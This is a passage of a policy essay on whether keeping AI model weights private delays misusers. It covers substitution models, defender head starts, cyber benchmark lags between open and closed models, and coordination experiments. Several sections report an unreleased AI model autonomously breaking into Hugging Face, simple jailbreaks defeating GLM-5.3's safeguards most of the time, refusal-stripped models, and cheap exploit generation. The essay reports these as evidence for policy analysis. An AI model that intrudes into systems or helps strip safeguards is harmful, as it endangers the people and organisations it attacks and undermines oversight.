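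The policy researcher Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this time an adaptation buffer. Once a model reaches a given level of capability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. A capability that at first requires a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. Toner therefore thinks that trying to keep a capability from misusers forever would fail and require increasingly intrusive controls. A limited delay is still worthwhile if governments and companies use it for measures such as securing critical infrastructure, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. They can also lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, which doesn't require delaying anything.

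*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. AISI measured the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, which it considers short.

### Warnings and small disasters

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones and expects that lead to last. His main worry is AI that turns against people. If the closed models were safe and the open ones were not, the closed models would have six months to warn people, help them prepare and work out a strategy. They would also remain more capable than the open models they were defending against.

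Alexander is neutral about open weights and does not conclude that anyone should restrict them now. He argues that governments rarely prepare for a disaster but react strongly after a small one. If criminals used open-weight models for hacking, the damage might run to billions of dollars, and governments would then act long before the internet collapsed. Similarly, AI would double the effectiveness of a biological attack before multiplying it by a thousand, and an attack that killed two people instead of one would cause a panic and a ban.

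Alexander admits that bioterrorism may be too rare for this to work, since AI could pass from the first stage to the second before anyone attempted an attack. The problem looks serious under some hypothetical numbers. If effectiveness doubled every four months, it would rise from twice to about a thousand times the original level in three years. If attempts happened at random, once every five years on average, there would be a 55% chance of no attempts in those three years. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent too, and thinks that hacking alone will get people's attention.

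A ban after the first disaster would not remove the models already in circulation. Waiting for a warning is therefore safer if the models released by then are only mildly dangerous, which depends on leading developers having held back the more capable ones.

### Who is delayed

So far, delay has been simple because it affected all misusers equally and cost defenders nothing. Commey drops both assumptions. The model has sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easy to get, and a scattered population of defenders. A developer with a finished model can choose from four policies:

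- **Controlled access:** the developer hosts the model or admits approved users.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model early, and everyone else gets the weights later.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes the weights immediately, with default safeguards that users can remove.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes them immediately with hardly any safeguards.

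Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers and defenders look for substitutes. Each group has a constant rate λ of finding one, which in the main example is 0.95 a year for the attackers and 0.70 for the defenders. Commey discounts the future at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year, so that later access counts for less. The expected discounted time for which a group has the capability is then

*A* = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

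This comes to 2.09 years for the attackers and 1.90 for the defenders. An immediate release would give both groups 2.86 years. Control therefore reduces the attackers' access by 27% and the defenders' by 33%. Commey calls this access inversion. It happens whenever attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do.

A related result concerns how much a release adds by a particular date. If a model has usefulness *q* to a group, releasing it adds

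*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

to the group's expected capability at time *t*. The exponential term is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. After one year, with equal usefulness, a release adds 0.39 to the attackers and 0.50 to the defenders. More generally, it adds more to the defenders if

*q*(defenders) / *q*(attackers) > e^(−(λ(attackers) − λ(defenders))*t*)

With these rates and a one-year horizon, the right-hand side is 0.78, so the defenders gain more unless the model is at least 1.28 times as useful to the attackers as to the defenders.

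The result can easily go the other way. In another of Commey's examples, attackers would take five years on average to find a substitute and defenders only eight months. A release then adds 3.7 times as much to the attackers' capability as to the defenders' within a year. A defender with good access to hosted models might well be in this position.

### When broad release beats control

A release that adds more to defenders than to sophisticated attackers may still be harmful, because it also helps opportunistic attackers and nobody can reverse it. Commey combines these effects in a simplified version of the model. Let *H* be the total harm, discounted over all future years, that sophisticated attackers would do if they had the capability from the start. Let *D* be how much worse broad release would be than control if these attackers could never find a substitute.

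Attackers who can find one do a share λ/(λ + ρ) of this harm even under control. Broad release is better when that share exceeds *D*/*H*. Writing θ for *D*/*H*, the threshold is

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

If θ is 0.6, the threshold is 0.525 a year, so broad release is better if attackers would take less than 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.8, they would have to take less than about nine months on average. If *D* is greater than *H*, there is no threshold, because control is better however quickly attackers find substitutes. If *D* is negative, broad release is always better.

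This makes the claim that restraint buys time more precise. In Commey's main example, attackers would still do 73% of the harm under control, so control prevents 27%. That may be worth a lot, but the developer has to weigh it against what defenders and ordinary users lose.

The model fits the weakest-link problem imperfectly. Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, and acknowledges that this leaves out events affecting both. The most important such event here is a rival publishing comparable weights, which gives attackers and defenders access on the same day. If most substitutes arrive this way, the two groups wait about equally long and access inversion largely disappears. The inversion is strongest when attackers rely on routes that defenders cannot or will not use, such as theft.

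### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can try to delay attackers without delaying defenders by giving selected defenders the model first. Landolt and colleagues explain why this head start matters in cybersecurity. Both sides have to find a flaw, but the attacker then has to write code to exploit it and strike, while the defender has to write a repair, test it, distribute it and wait for users to install it. Distributing the repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the software to locate the flaw. Giving both sides a better model speeds both up, but the defender still has more steps to complete.

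Early access is useful only if defenders finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy their protection at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, Commey's probability of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In one example, defenders take two years on average, attackers take three months to find a substitute, and the window lasts a year. The probability of success is only 11%. A longer window would barely help, because the attackers have usually found their substitute long before it closes. The same formula gives much better odds with the rates from Commey's main example, in which defenders take about five months and attackers about 13:

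| Length of window | Defenders 5 months, attackers 13 months | Defenders 2 years, attackers 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 8% |
| 6 months | 60% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 11% |

These are the odds for one representative defender, so they say nothing about organisations that never got early access.

Evidence on how fast defenders work is mixed. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. In a progress report on the programme, Anthropic noted that the finder of a software flaw conventionally waits 90 days before disclosing it, or about 45 days after a fix becomes available. On that timetable, a few months would be enough for many repairs. But the security expert Schneier pointed out in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the programme had found many flaws and that users or developers had patched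 almost none of them. He distrusted the data, partly because Anthropic had released so few details. Mozilla had more success repairing Firefox, but few software projects have comparable resources.

### How the four policies compare

Commey compares the policies in a fuller model, in which large gaps in capability do disproportionate harm. With the main example's numbers, a defender-first window of 1.72 years does best, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights. Controlled access is clearly worse, and minimally restricted release is worst. The model caps the window at two years and the best value is close to that cap, so the length is not a recommendation.

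Commey then varies 13 inputs across 2,048 combinations and counts how often each policy is best:

| Policy | Standard ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With narrower ranges, controlled access wins only 7.7% of the time, so it will win more often for someone who considers extreme outcomes plausible than for someone who does not. These figures are not probabilities that a policy is right.

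The assumed benefits of openness matter at least as much as how quickly attackers find substitutes. Controlled access comes out ahead in 31.5% of the combinations where those benefits are smallest and 6.5% of those where they are largest. It also does worse when closed systems carry serious risks of their own, such as a provider being hacked.

No policy is best in every case, so the model does not support a general rule that restraint is good or bad. It does suggest that a developer should consider giving defenders early access before choosing immediate release or indefinite control.

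### The case that withholding hurts defenders

The most serious objection to restraint is that defenders may lose more from it than attackers. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) makes this argument. By early August, 235 companies had signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban. If attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. Closed models can also fail or be hacked, and if everyone depends on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. Open models let many independent teams look for weaknesses and develop safeguards.

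The letter compares open weights to open-source software, whose security benefits from public scrutiny. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) offers some theoretical support for that comparison. In the paper's game, hackers choose which systems to search for flaws. Closed systems are harder to examine, so they attract mainly hackers who expect a large reward. Malicious hackers usually stand to gain more than honest ones. If enough hackers take part, malicious ones are more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

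However, Park and Park study software flaws that somebody can repair. With open weights, the greatest concern is often a model that works as intended but helps the wrong person. Public scrutiny can reveal that danger, but the developer cannot fix the copies people already have.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-known example supporting the letter's argument is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by an unreleased OpenAI model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous system entered through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend.

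The company's security team wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. It first tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. The disclosure did not name these models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own computers, so neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left the company. The work took hours instead of the usual days. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026) that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to provide them.

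The incident is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct defenders when they most need help, but it is weaker evidence for releasing more models. GLM 5.2 was already public, so it would have made no difference to Hugging Face if another developer had withheld a similar model.

A developer can also help responders without publishing anything. Commey suggests that a provider could give identified responders an emergency mode with fewer restrictions, or supply a vetted model for them to run privately. Hugging Face recommended having a self-hosted model ready, and said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

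*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) expects open weights to help mainly with parts of everyday defence, such as sorting possible flaws, drafting repairs and examining private code that a company cannot send to an outside provider. The company saves on access fees but has to pay for computing, engineering and checking, so a cheap model that raises many false alarms could cost more overall.

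### Why biology may be different

In a July 2026 statement, which Anthropic published in response to the debate, Amodei accepts much of the letter but not its claim about defence. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to help attackers more as to help defenders more. In biology, a capable model might let somebody quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when it goes well, as it did during Covid-19.

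A short delay also achieves less when defences are slow. If defenders need 12 months, a five-month head start shortens the dangerous period by 42%. If they need three years, it shortens it by only 14%. One developer's restraint is therefore most useful against threats that defenders can deal with quickly, and many of the worst biological threats take longer. Even so, five fewer months of exposure to a possible pandemic could be very valuable.

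The balance in cybersecurity is also uncertain. Zhang notes that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender has to guard against every attack, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage in the short term. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reconsiders the danger after a wave of critical software flaws in October. Lambert, who supports open models, takes the strain on security teams as a sign that the system is working, but expects the surge in newly discovered flaws to last a long time.

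### Determined attackers and casual misusers

Much of the disagreement comes from people picturing different misusers. A well-funded criminal group or a state can search widely for substitutes and remove a model's safeguards. Withholding one model may delay such a misuser, but default safeguards on a published model will hardly affect it.

In Commey's model, a release adds close to 1 to casual misusers' capability after a year, compared with 0.39 for sophisticated attackers. The case for control depends heavily on how much harm casual misusers do. Controlled access comes out ahead in only 2.5% of the combinations with the least casual misuse, but in 38.2% of those with the most.

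Default safeguards can also work against this group. Commey's main example assumes that they deter 62% of casual misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders. The deterrent is weaker if somebody else has already removed the safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that the platform hosted more than 6,500 models altered in this way in July.

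A rival's release may also end the delay for the two groups at different times. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing it, but recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised chips. A state could do that almost immediately, while someone with a laptop would have to wait for a smaller model of similar ability or pay somebody else to run the large one.

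## How closely the released models substitute for one another

The minimum rule is exact only if a misuser who cannot get one model can switch to another with little loss. Two gaps determine whether this is possible. The gap between the best closed model and the best open one determines how long a leading developer delays misusers by keeping its weights private. The gap between the best open model and the next best determines how much a releaser achieves by withholding a model. Most releasers need to know the second gap, but evaluators have measured the first far more often.

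### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI's July 2026 comparison used two kinds of cybersecurity test. One was a set of 70 short tasks. Their difficulty ranged from suitable for someone with a technical background but little security knowledge to suitable for someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

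The other kind of test was a longer simulated attack. In "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network of about 20 computers, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as a closed model almost seven months older. This result gives the upper end of the four-to-seven-month range, which was six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI also cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

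In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026). Its cyber index combines several tests into one score. By then, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, which scored 160. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) places that between GPT-5.4, from March, at 157 and GPT-5.5, from April, at 162. The leading closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

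*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models trail closed ones in general ability. It takes an open model's score on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. On 3 December, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

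### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is over which end date to use when measuring the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and its lag grew by a day each day after that. AISI counted from one release to the other, whereas Epoch AI counted up to October. GLM-5.3 was out by September, so AISI's method would give it a lag of roughly five months. The lag at release measures how long closed developers kept an ability from the public, while the current lag measures how far behind the leaders a misuser is today.

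The lag also depends on which ability is measured. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the open model GLM-5.2 on several abilities in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The model resembled a closed model from four months earlier in cybersecurity and one from six months earlier in overall ability. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, averaged the gap in general ability over the leading open models since January.

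| Measurement | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General | Leading models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
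| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka | General | Ergo | 6 months |

Public tests probably make open models look closer to closed models than they are, because developers can train on the tests, deliberately or not. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed by four to six months on nine public tests and by eight to ten months on eight private ones. Part of the larger gap may be artificial, since people running private tests sometimes use outside hosts that serve open models at reduced quality. But CAISI found a similar discrepancy when it ran the weights on its own servers. Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own private programming test.

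Finally, test results depend on how many tokens (small chunks of text) the tester lets a model process. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a Lyptus Research study that put open models 5.7 months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. When the researchers raised one closed model's limit from two million tokens to ten million, the length of the tasks it could handle rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of human work. Someone who misuses an open model and lets it process many tokens may therefore get more out of it than a test with a low limit would suggest.

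Raschka notes that private developers may also have reached each score earlier than the public record shows, but the published estimates of the lag all fall between about two and ten months. No open model yet fully substitutes for the best closed one, so a leading developer that keeps its weights private delays misusers.

### The gap among open models

If Z.AI had never published GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June, misusers would have been limited to DeepSeek V4-Pro for about six weeks, until Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. Kimi K3 is better at hacking than GLM-5.2, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

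What those six weeks were worth depends on how much worse V4-Pro was. Results from the British and American institutes allow a rough comparison:

| Test | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing exploits (ExploitBench) | Not tested | 21% or 24% | 32% | 57% |
| Average step reached in the simulated network, out of 32 | Behind GLM-5.2 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
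| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 32% (estimated from some of the tasks) | 39% | Not tested | 71% |
| Olympiad-level science (FrontierScience) | 74% | 75% | Not tested | 83% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 91% | Not tested | 96% |

V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 were interchangeable for answering science questions. GLM-5.2 was somewhat better at short hacking tasks and clearly better at the long attack. On AISI's short tasks, V4-Pro matched a closed model from November 2025 and GLM-5.2 matched one from February 2026, a gap of about three months of progress.

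Differences of two or three points mean little, since GLM-5.2's exploit score is 21% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the later joint assessment. Kimi K3's lead of eight points or more is harder to dismiss, but even that model never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The most capable closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws tested.

GLM-5.3 opened a wider gap. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview had first done in April. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but others also found a large advance. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in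 tests by the security firm Irregular, the firm's best result so far for an open model. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), Japan's AI Safety Institute judged the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code.

In mid-October GLM-5.3 still led the open models on Epoch AI's cyber index. If Z.AI had withheld it, attackers who wanted an open model would have had to fall back on a model like Kimi K3, which had failed at the stage that matters most. Z.AI's restraint would therefore have achieved much more in September than in June.

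### When repetition makes up for weakness

A weaker model can substitute for a stronger one if failed attempts have little consequence for the misuser, who can keep trying. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network in one run out of ten, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. The formula for the unilateralist's curse also applies here, with attempts in place of developers and *p* as the chance that each attempt succeeds.

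A model with *p* = 0.7 has a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. A model with *p* = 0.1 needs 22 attempts to reach 90%. At $50 a run, close to what AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, those 22 attempts would cost about $1,100. That is a minor expense for a criminal group, so the two models would be fairly good substitutes for this purpose.

One success in ten runs is a very rough measurement, and the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%. The simulated network also has no defenders or alarms that could detect the 21 failures. Repeated attempts don't help if *p* is zero, which may have been the case for Kimi K3 on the final stage of exploit development.

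Repeated attempts suit tasks in which the misuser can check each result immediately and in private, such as searching a downloaded copy of a program for flaws. They are poorly suited to growing a pathogen, because each attempt takes days or weeks and uses up materials, and a novice may not be able to tell why it failed. A small difference in the quality of advice could therefore matter more in biology than in hacking.

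### Biology is harder to compare

Official evaluators have published much less on how open models compare in dangerous biology. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 recorded whether the model answered sensitive questions, and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models and many more than the American ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind leading closed models on biology and cyber tasks, but that result doesn't show how it compares with other open models.

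The near-identical science scores of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro suggest that either would do for looking up facts. But making a biological weapon also takes practical laboratory skill, which short exam answers hardly test. OpenAI's gpt-oss study found a clear difference between open models in troubleshooting unpublished protocols, although only OpenAI's model had received extra training. It would be reasonable to treat open models as close substitutes for one another in textbook biology, but to leave open whether they are in laboratory work.

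### Hardware, cost, skill and language

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Tunguz, 2026). Even if each parameter takes up only half a byte, the weights fill 1,400 gigabytes, and a gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory would hold about 2% of them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips. If each rents for an illustrative $3 an hour, they would cost $192 an hour, or about $4,600 a day. A ransomware gang could afford this, but most individuals could not.

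However, users don't need their own hardware to run an open-weight model, because companies host these models and charge for each request, though this gives the host a chance to notice abuse. Compression also reduces the hardware a model needs. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 and reproduced Z.AI's published scores on two tests, so the compression seems to have had little effect on the model's performance.

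Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports 2025 research finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI systems within a year or less. Someone limited to a home computer may therefore be up to a year behind the leading closed models, compared with a few months for someone who can rent a cluster.

Prices mostly encourage switching to open models. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could pay for 38 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with GLM-5.2. Working exploits are also affordable. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 produced them for six releases of Firefox at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that Mozilla had published in the source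 code but not yet sent to users.

Lack of skill is a bigger obstacle, but it hinders switching from a hosted model to a downloaded one more than switching between downloaded models. A person who has only used a chatbot has to learn a good deal before running a large model privately. Someone who already runs one open model can usually try another with little extra effort, because the tools are much the same.

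Language is probably a minor barrier to substitution among the leading models. The Chinese models among them do well on English-language tests, and computer code is the same everywhere. Language may matter more for tasks such as fraud in a less widely spoken language, which only some of the models could write convincingly.

### How long safeguards last

Safeguards keep models from being perfect substitutes if a misuser refused by one model is also refused by the next. On current evidence, this happens mainly with blunt requests. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most questions with an openly malicious purpose. Publicly known tricks for getting around its refusals tended to make its answers less detailed, so a casual user who copied one from the internet might have learned less.

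The models generally complied with requests that could equally have come from a security researcher. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten exploit-development tasks, and SaferAI reported no refusals in its cyber and biology tasks. V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's testers, who simply asked again. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude's.

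All of these testers used prompts alone. Someone who has the weights can often remove the refusals altogether.

Filtering the training data lasts longer than other safeguards, and it is the only one that makes a released model a much worse choice for someone determined to misuse it. But that person will then look for a comparable model whose developer did no filtering, so even filtering protects mainly against people who cannot or do not switch.

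### Which models misusers choose

All the measurements above concern what misusers could do, and the public evidence on what they actually do is much poorer. Known cases will also tend to overstate the share of misuse that involves hosted models, because the provider of a hosted model can see and report abuse, while nobody monitors a copy on a private computer. A company that bans an account usually cannot tell whether the person gave up, opened another account or downloaded an open-weight model.

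People have posted thousands of models on Hugging Face with the refusals removed, which shows some demand for unrestricted tools. Many of the people downloading these models may be researchers, hobbyists or writers annoyed by a chatbot.

Another approach is to see what happens after a much stronger open model comes out. If misusers switch easily and the model makes a real difference, attacks should increase. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert looked for an increase and saw little public sign of one. Lambert concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if somebody had accidentally published the weights of Claude Mythos Preview in April. After the wave of critical software flaws in October, Lambert largely stood by this conclusion but was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

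A month with little reported misuse is hard to interpret. Misusers may have been slow to switch, which would count against the minimum rule, or they may already have had good enough tools, which would support it. They may also have switched but been held up by the other steps in an attack. Lambert points out that an attacker with one of the Firefox exploits must still set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. Some attacks also come to light only months later.

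### Where the minimum rule is close to true

The rule can be made more realistic by applying it separately to each kind of misuser. Let *S*ⱼ be the set of models that group *j* is able and willing to use, and *h*ᵢⱼ the hazard of model *i* in that group's hands. The group's overall hazard is then

*H*ⱼ = max(*h*ᵢⱼ), taken over the models *i* in *S*ⱼ

Some made-up numbers show how this changes the result:

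| | Large open model | Small open model | Hosted model with safeguards | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded group | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Person with a gaming computer | Cannot run it | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Casual chatbot user | Would not try | Would not try | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each group has a different weakest link. If the first developer withholds the large model, only the well-funded group's hazard falls, from 0.9 to 0.5. Withholding the small model affects only the person with the gaming computer. Better safeguards on the hosted model reduce the danger from the casual user, even though far more dangerous models are freely available. Each of the three developers can therefore reduce the danger from one group, but they could not all do this if everyone chose from the same list.

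The minimum rule is most accurate for well-resourced attackers who want something that several open models already do about equally well, because one releaser's restraint then makes almost no difference. Examples include looking up advanced science and carrying out short, moderately difficult hacking tasks, which the attacker can repeat cheaply in private.

The minimum rule is a poor guide to the most advanced cyber abilities in the weeks or months when a single open model is clearly ahead, as GLM-5.3 was in September. It is a worse guide for casual misusers, who rarely look for another model. In laboratory biology, nobody has published a comparison of leading open models that shows how much a misuser loses by switching, so a releaser who relies on the rule there is guessing that the models are close substitutes.

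## Whether other developers would hold back too

When one open model is clearly ahead, as GLM-5.3 was in September, its developer could protect people by withholding it. That protection would last only until another developer released a similar model, so it depends heavily on how rivals respond to the restraint. They may hold back too, ignore it, or hurry to release a model of their own. A good example or a believable promise can be enough to make them hold back in an assurance game, but not in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

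For decades, economists have tested how people behave when the lowest contribution determines the outcome for everyone. The record of what AI developers have done is shorter and harder to interpret.

### How large groups fail in the laboratory

The best-known experiment is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. In each round, every member of a group chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A higher number meant more effort or, for our purposes, more caution. If *k* is a person's own number and *m* is the lowest number anybody chose, that person earned this many dollars:

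0.60 + 0.20*m* − 0.10*k*

Everyone earned $1.30 if they all chose 7 and $0.70 if they all chose 1. Somebody who chose 7 while another person chose 1 got only $0.10. Choosing one number lower than everyone else saved a player 10 cents but lost them 20, so the only reason to choose a low number was fear that somebody else would.

That fear was enough to ruin large groups. In all seven groups of 14 to 16 people, the minimum was at 1 after the third round. But 12 of 14 pairs reached 7 when the same two people kept playing together. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, combines these results with those of later experiments on similar games. The table shows the lowest choice in the fifth round:

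| Group size | Number of groups | Minimum of 7 (best) | Minimum of 1 (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The release game predicts this pattern. A player who chooses 7 instead of 1 gives up $0.60 for a possible benefit of $1.20, so *c*/*B* is 0.5. To justify choosing 7 in a pair, the player needs to be 50% sure that the other person will also choose 7, but in a group of 15 the player needs to be 95% sure of each of the other 14.

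Van Huyck and colleagues also ran a version in which choosing a high number cost nothing. According to *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann's (2006) survey of these experiments, groups then quickly settled on 7, but coordination failed again once the cost returned. Similarly, an AI developer that keeps its weights private because it earns more that way has not shown that it would do so at a loss.

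Small groups have given more encouraging results. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the prediction that people free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. When players moved one after another, the results strongly confirmed it. When they moved at the same time, they got only part of the way to the ideal outcome. These games had two players, and later experiments showed that the encouraging results did not extend to games with more than three.

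In the laboratory, moving in turn helps because the second player can see what the first has done, and a contribution is final. Developers can see one another's releases, but they cannot see restraint in the same way, because a developer that withholds a model today may publish it next week.

### When nobody knows how much caution is enough

Players in van Huyck and colleagues' game knew exactly what each number was worth, but developers do not know how capable a model must be before publishing it becomes dangerous. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) studied how this kind of uncertainty affects a group.

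Students played in groups of ten, and each started with 20 tokens. Contributing the first ten tokens cost €0.10 each, and the rest cost €0.50 each. Every token contributed also paid €0.05 to each member of the group. Under the weakest-link rule, all ten members lost €15 unless every member contributed a minimum number of tokens. Under the sum rule, they avoided the loss if the group's total was high enough, regardless of who had contributed.

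Before choosing, the students could make non-binding pledges and suggest what the group should do. The table shows the average chance that a group avoided the loss:

| Tokens needed per person | Weakest link | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 15, known in advance | 90% | 60% |
| Somewhere from 14 to 16 | 46% | 74% |
| Somewhere from 10 to 20 | 15% | 50% |

With a known threshold, the weakest-link groups did very well, and 99% of their members contributed 15 tokens or more. One reason is that contributing was cheap compared with the loss it helped to avoid. Contributing 15 tokens cost €3.50, of which the contributor got €0.75 back, and the loss was €15. That makes *c*/*B* about 0.18, so for contributing to be worthwhile, each person had to be about 83% sure that each of the others would contribute too. With van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs, someone in a group of ten would have to be 93% sure.

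Uncertainty led a few people to contribute very little, though average generosity did not fall. The others could make up for these low contributions under the sum rule but not under the weakest-link rule. When the threshold could be anywhere from 10 to 20 tokens, about 5% of the students in the weakest-link groups contributed nothing. If such people are spread at random, about 40% of groups of ten will contain at least one. In the experiment, 40% of the groups were certain to fail because somebody had contributed fewer than ten tokens.

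For open weights, this favours a definite limit, such as a score on an agreed test above which nobody releases a model's weights. If developers only commit to being careful, each has to guess what the others mean by careful. However, Carlsson and colleagues' subjects knew that meeting the threshold would protect them, whereas developers could agree on a test score and still be wrong about the score at which models become dangerous.

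### Talk and leadership

The pledges helped most when players knew the threshold and so had something definite to promise. Every group first played a round without pledges and without learning the result. When the threshold was known, 30% of the weakest-link groups would have avoided the loss in that round, compared with 90% after pledges. When the threshold was most uncertain, the figure rose only from 2% to 15%.

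The payoffs also affect whether a promise is believable. Devetag and Ortmann discuss a stag hunt in which two players get 1,000 each if both cooperate. A player who plays safe gets 800 whatever the other does, and one who cooperates alone gets nothing. The players often failed to coordinate when they could not communicate, but never when both could send a message before choosing.

In another version, playing safe earns a player 900 if the other player cooperates and 700 if not. The game theorist Robert Aumann predicted that promises would be less credible here, because even a player who plans to play safe wants the other to cooperate. Devetag and Ortmann cite two experiments that support the prediction. A developer that would gain most by being the only one to release has the same reason to encourage its rivals to hold back, so they should be wary of its assurances.

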